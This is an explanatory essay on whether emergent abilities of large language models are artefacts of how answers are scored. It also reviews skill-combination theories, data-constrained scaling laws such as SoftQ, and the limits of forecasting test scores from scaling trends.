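In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued that many of the sudden gains that Wei and colleagues called emergent abilities come from how researchers score the answers. An exact-match score, for instance, gives no credit for an answer with one wrong digit.

If each of ten steps is right with probability p, independently of the others, the whole answer is right with probability p^10.

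| Accuracy per step | Average number of wrong steps | All ten steps right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 5 | 0.1% |
| 0.80 | 2 | 11% |
| 0.95 | 0.5 | 60% |
| 0.99 | 0.1 | 90% |

On a task that requires ten correct steps, raising the accuracy of each step from 0.80 to 0.95 lifts the success rate from 11 to 60 per cent. The average number of wrong steps improves more steadily, from 2 to 0.5. A small test also exaggerates the jump, because a model with an accuracy of 0.50 per step would probably get none of 100 questions right and appear to lack the ability altogether.

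Schaeffer and colleagues tested this explanation on four GPT-3 models, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When they replaced exact match with token edit distance, which counts the changes needed to correct an answer, scores for the same outputs improved smoothly with model size. With a larger test set, even the smallest model did better than chance on exact match. Accuracy also fell roughly geometrically with the length of the answer, as the formula predicts. They acknowledge that the steps aren't independent. If a model solved 80 per cent of problems perfectly and got every step of the others wrong, its accuracy per step would be 0.80, but its success rate would be 80 per cent instead of the 11 per cent given by the formula.

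Multiple-choice tests impose a different threshold, because a model gets credit only if it gives the correct option the highest probability. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the general case, in which a hidden score rises smoothly with the logarithm of scale but the test records only whether the score has passed a fixed value. The result on a single question then jumps from 0 to 1, but the average over many questions jumps only if most of them cross the threshold at about the same scale. A threshold therefore can't fully explain a sharp rise across a whole test, because the questions must also have something in common.

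In BIG-Bench, Schaeffer and colleagues found possible emergence under at most 5 of 39 metrics. Two metrics, exact match and multiple-choice grade, accounted for more than 92 per cent of the cases of emergence that other researchers had identified by hand. On tasks where the performance of Google's LaMDA models seemed to jump under multiple-choice grade, the jumps disappeared under the Brier score, the squared error of the predicted probabilities. Schaeffer and colleagues also created jumps in image networks, where nobody had reported any, by choosing suitable metrics.

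The count of 5 metrics depends on an imperfect measure of emergence. It divides the range of scores by a typical change between neighbouring model sizes, calculated as the square root of the median squared change. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of four models scoring 5, 10, 20 and 90 per cent. The result is 8.5, too low to count as emergence despite the jump from 20 to 90 per cent. Adding two smaller models that also score 5 per cent would double the result to 17 without changing the jump. The cases identified by hand don't have this problem.

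### How much can the metric explain?

The formula of Schaeffer and colleagues also limits how sharp a rise can be, which weakens their explanation. In their example, the loss per token falls as a power of N, and the probability of getting every token right in an L-token answer is e^(−L·loss). If the exponent is 0.34 and the loss has no floor, N must grow about 8,700-fold for this probability to rise from 10 to 90 per cent. A longer answer moves the rise to a larger N but doesn't make it any sharper on a logarithmic axis.

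For the same rise to fit within a tenfold increase in N, the loss on those tokens would need to fall with an exponent of about 1.3, far higher than the exponents measured for language models' average loss. Any ability that appears within a tenfold increase in N must therefore involve tokens whose loss falls unusually fast, even if exact match makes the rise look sharper. This fits the skill account, in which tokens that need the same skill improve together, and also a spectral account in which the network learns the few modes that matter for the task over a narrow range of N.

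*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) reports jumps in performance that remain even with continuous scores. It tracked models during training by testing them on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, and C-Eval, its Chinese counterpart. Accuracy, the probability of the correct answer and the Brier score all began to improve only once the average training loss fell below a certain value. The paper therefore proposes defining emergence by loss instead of model size.

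This shows that the delay isn't just an effect of scoring answers as right or wrong, but it is weaker evidence of how suddenly models learn, because a narrow range of loss can correspond to a wide range of compute. By the formula of Hoffmann and colleagues, reducing the loss from 2.2 to 2.1 nats takes about four times the compute. Questions in different subjects may also share an obstacle. A model that can't yet connect an answer with its letter will fail many of them, and its accuracy on all of them can improve once it learns to do so.

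The survey also lists tasks where the jump remains after changing the metric, including modular arithmetic, questions about the periodic table and translation into phonetic symbols. The metric therefore doesn't explain every jump. The underlying learning may still be gradual, since a steep but continuous curve looks like a jump when only a few model sizes are compared.

Repeated training runs provide better evidence. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) trained addition models with different random seeds and tested whether they could generalise to numbers of other lengths. The models' exact-match scores formed separate clusters instead of spreading around an average. To check whether the all-or-nothing scoring caused this, the researchers also measured the largest loss on any token in the answer. The runs still formed clusters, even though this measure varies continuously with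 the token losses.

The result contradicts the simplest linear model, in which every run should have learned a mode to about the same degree, but it is compatible with modes that follow S-shaped curves in a layered network. If a run takes 1,000 steps to acquire an ability, but the step at which it starts varies by 10,000 between seeds, then at any moment most runs will either not have started the change or have finished it. The clusters show that each run changes quickly compared with the variation in when runs start to change. So far, this has been shown only on a small arithmetic task.

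A similar claim about a small language model is much weaker. Hong and Hong (2025), in *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, trained a model with 3.6 million parameters to predict Shakespeare's text one character at a time. They found that statistics such as word length and the number of correctly spelled words changed suddenly, with no matching change in the loss. But a word counts as correct only if every character is right, so the metric argument applies to these statistics too.

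Other critics doubt that the tests measure new abilities at all. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) quotes Lu and colleagues, who attribute the supposed abilities to a combination of memory, linguistic knowledge and in-context learning (the use of examples in the prompt). If Lu and colleagues are right, scores on many tasks could jump together because the tasks all depend on in-context learning, without the model gaining a separate skill for each. The timing of the jump would also depend on the prompt, which is one reason *From Approximation to Emergence* recommends checking whether a jump survives changes to the prompt, the metric and the subset of data, and whether the model contains a matching mechanism.

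### Combinations of skills

Many abilities require several skills at once. In *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* (2023), Sanjeev Arora and Anirudh Goyal studied how competence at such combinations grows with scale. They assumed that each piece of text draws on a random set of skills, and that a model's failures to understand text account for its excess loss. Because the skills are mixed at random, a low overall failure rate implies a low failure rate on most skills.

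Arora and Goyal's main result is that, in their framework, reducing the excess loss by a factor of k gives the same guarantee for sets of k skills as the original model had for single skills. As a simple approximation, suppose a model fails at each skill 5 per cent of the time, independently. It then fails at a pair about 10 per cent of the time. A larger model that fails at single skills half as often, 2.5 per cent of the time, fails at pairs about 5 per cent of the time, which was the smaller model's failure rate for single skills. With an exponent near 0.3, halving the excess loss takes roughly ten times the parameters.

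A thousand skills form about 8 trillion sets of five, so a model can't have seen most of them in training. If it handles them anyway, it must be combining skills it learned in other contexts. An estimate of its abilities based on how often each complete combination occurs in the training text would then be far too low.

The theory assumes the scaling law, so it doesn't explain why the loss falls as a power law. It also treats competence at a skill as a success rate that improves gradually, so it doesn't require sudden learning. An ability that combines many skills may still appear late and rise steeply, for the same reason that success on a ten-step task does. The assumption of random mixing is the theory's weak point. The parity experiments of Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark showed that networks sometimes fail to learn a combination at all unless they are also trained on its parts.

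### What a forecaster would need to know

To forecast an ability with the skill account, a researcher would need to know how often the relevant skill helps with prediction, how learning time depends on frequency, and whether the skill has prerequisites. They would also need a known skill to calibrate the forecast. Nam and colleagues made this kind of forecast for parity tasks, predicting four skills from a network trained on one. No one seems to have published a forecast of a language model's ability based on a measured skill frequency.

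Even if skill frequencies were known exactly, the forecast could be far off. Suppose that by step 1,000 a network has learned a skill used on one token in 10,000, and we want to predict when it will learn a skill 100 times rarer. If learning time is inversely proportional to frequency p, it will do so at step 100,000. If time grows as p^−0.81, as Michaud and colleagues measured in parity networks, it will do so at about step 42,000. If time grows roughly as p^−2, as *Effective Frontiers* reports for one experiment, it will do so at about step 10 million. Estimating frequencies in real text would add more error, because the existing method of finding skills from gradients gave the wrong slope even on a task with known frequencies.

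Forecasting from the spectrum would require knowing the eigenvalues of the modes the network hasn't yet learned, and the target's weight along those modes. Small models don't reveal this part of the spectrum, because the measurable power law is only about as long as the smaller of N and D. A forecaster therefore has to assume that the spectrum continues in the same way, but a break would contradict that assumption. Predicting an ability instead of the average loss would also require knowing which modes the ability depends on.

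Researchers can avoid part of this problem by using statistics of the text, which they can measure without training a larger model. Cagnetta and colleagues' theory implies a break for WikiText at contexts of about 32 tokens. This would be a forecast based on the cause of the break, but their experiments didn't extend far enough to test it. Without such information, forecasters depend on the early part of the curve, which wasn't enough to predict what followed a sharp break in four-digit addition.

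### A joint law for limited data

The skill account has had some success predicting average loss when training data is scarce. In *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained models with 72 million to 1.4 billion parameters on 100 to 400 million unique tokens, making several passes over the text. They chose the number of passes, the learning rate and the strength of weight decay (a penalty that discourages large parameters) separately for each of the 20 combinations of model and dataset size.

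The formula of Hoffmann and colleagues has separate terms for parameters and data, so it predicts that increasing the data from 100 to 400 million tokens lowers the loss by the same amount for every model. In the experiments, the loss fell more for larger models. This makes sense if small models lack the capacity to use the additional data.

Xu and colleagues started from the quantization model's separate limits for parameters and data, and combined them in a formula they call SoftQ, where U is the number of different tokens:

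L = E + (A·N^(−ρ) + B·U^(−ρ/(1+α)))^(α/ρ)

The constant ρ controls how sharply one limit replaces the other. Setting ρ to 1 gives their simpler Quanta law, and a very large ρ gives the strict bottleneck of Michaud and colleagues. The table compares the laws by root mean squared error in nats, and its last column uses separate experiments by Kim and colleagues. Niklas Muennighoff and co-authors designed their 2023 law for repeated data, where each further pass over the data helps less.

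| Law | Fitted constants | All 20 points | Forecast for 400 million tokens | Kim and colleagues' data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 5 | 0.027 | 0.031 | 0.040 |
| Muennighoff and colleagues | 7 | 0.023 | 0.033 | 0.033 |
| Quanta | 4 | 0.013 | 0.015 | 0.024 |
| SoftQ | 5 | 0.008 | 0.006 | 0.008 |

The forecasts in the fourth column used only the runs with up to 300 million tokens. SoftQ has the same number of constants as Hoffmann and colleagues' formula, but its error was about a fifth as large. However, the five forecast points used only a third more data than the largest runs in the fit, so this was a short extrapolation.

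The results are good evidence that model size and data interact when text is repeated, but much weaker evidence for quanta. The spectral law of Maloney and colleagues, L0·(1/N + 1/D)^α, also combines model size and data inside a power, but Xu and colleagues didn't include it in the comparison. Kaplan and colleagues had used a combined formula in 2020, and SoftQ becomes that formula with an added floor when ρ = 1 + α. A fairer test would fit the data exponent freely and check whether it comes out as α/(1+α), the value for skills, or α, the value for Gaussian-like modes.

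The fitted constants are also too unstable to infer the frequencies of skills from. On their own data, Xu and colleagues got α = 0.14, ρ = 0.80 and a floor of 0.31 nats. On the data of Kim and colleagues, the same formula gave α = 0.59, ρ = 1.45 and a floor of 2.44 nats. When Xu and colleagues left out the runs with 400 million tokens, the floor on their own data fell almost to zero. As with the BNSL, a formula can forecast nearby losses well even when its constants are uncertain.

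### Do test scores extrapolate?

Most practical forecasts of ability extrapolate a test score directly, or predict a larger model's loss and convert it into a score, rather than using skill frequencies or spectra. OpenAI used the direct approach before releasing GPT-4 in 2023. It forecast GPT-4's success on a subset of HumanEval, a set of programming problems, from models trained with at most a thousandth of the compute. The company extrapolated the average logarithm of the success rate. Taking the logarithm turns a product of probabilities into a sum, which avoids much of the distortion that Schaeffer and colleagues describe.

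Such successes don't seem to be typical. Nicholas Lourie, Michael Hu and Kyunghyun Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined existing results and found predictable scaling in only 39 per cent of cases. Apparently minor changes to an experiment could also change the trend completely. So a forecaster who has seen a smooth trend on one test can't assume there will be one on another test, or on the same test under slightly different conditions.

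Multiple-choice scores are hard to forecast partly because they also depend on the probabilities of the wrong options. Suppose a larger model raises the probability of the correct answer from 2 to 4 per cent. Its loss on that answer falls by 0.69 nats, a large improvement. But if the probability of a tempting wrong answer rises from 3 to 6 per cent, the model still gets the question wrong. Rylan Schaeffer and co-authors identified this problem in a 2024 follow-up study and concluded that a forecaster must also predict how the probabilities of particular wrong options change with scale, because the loss on correct answers doesn't contain that information.
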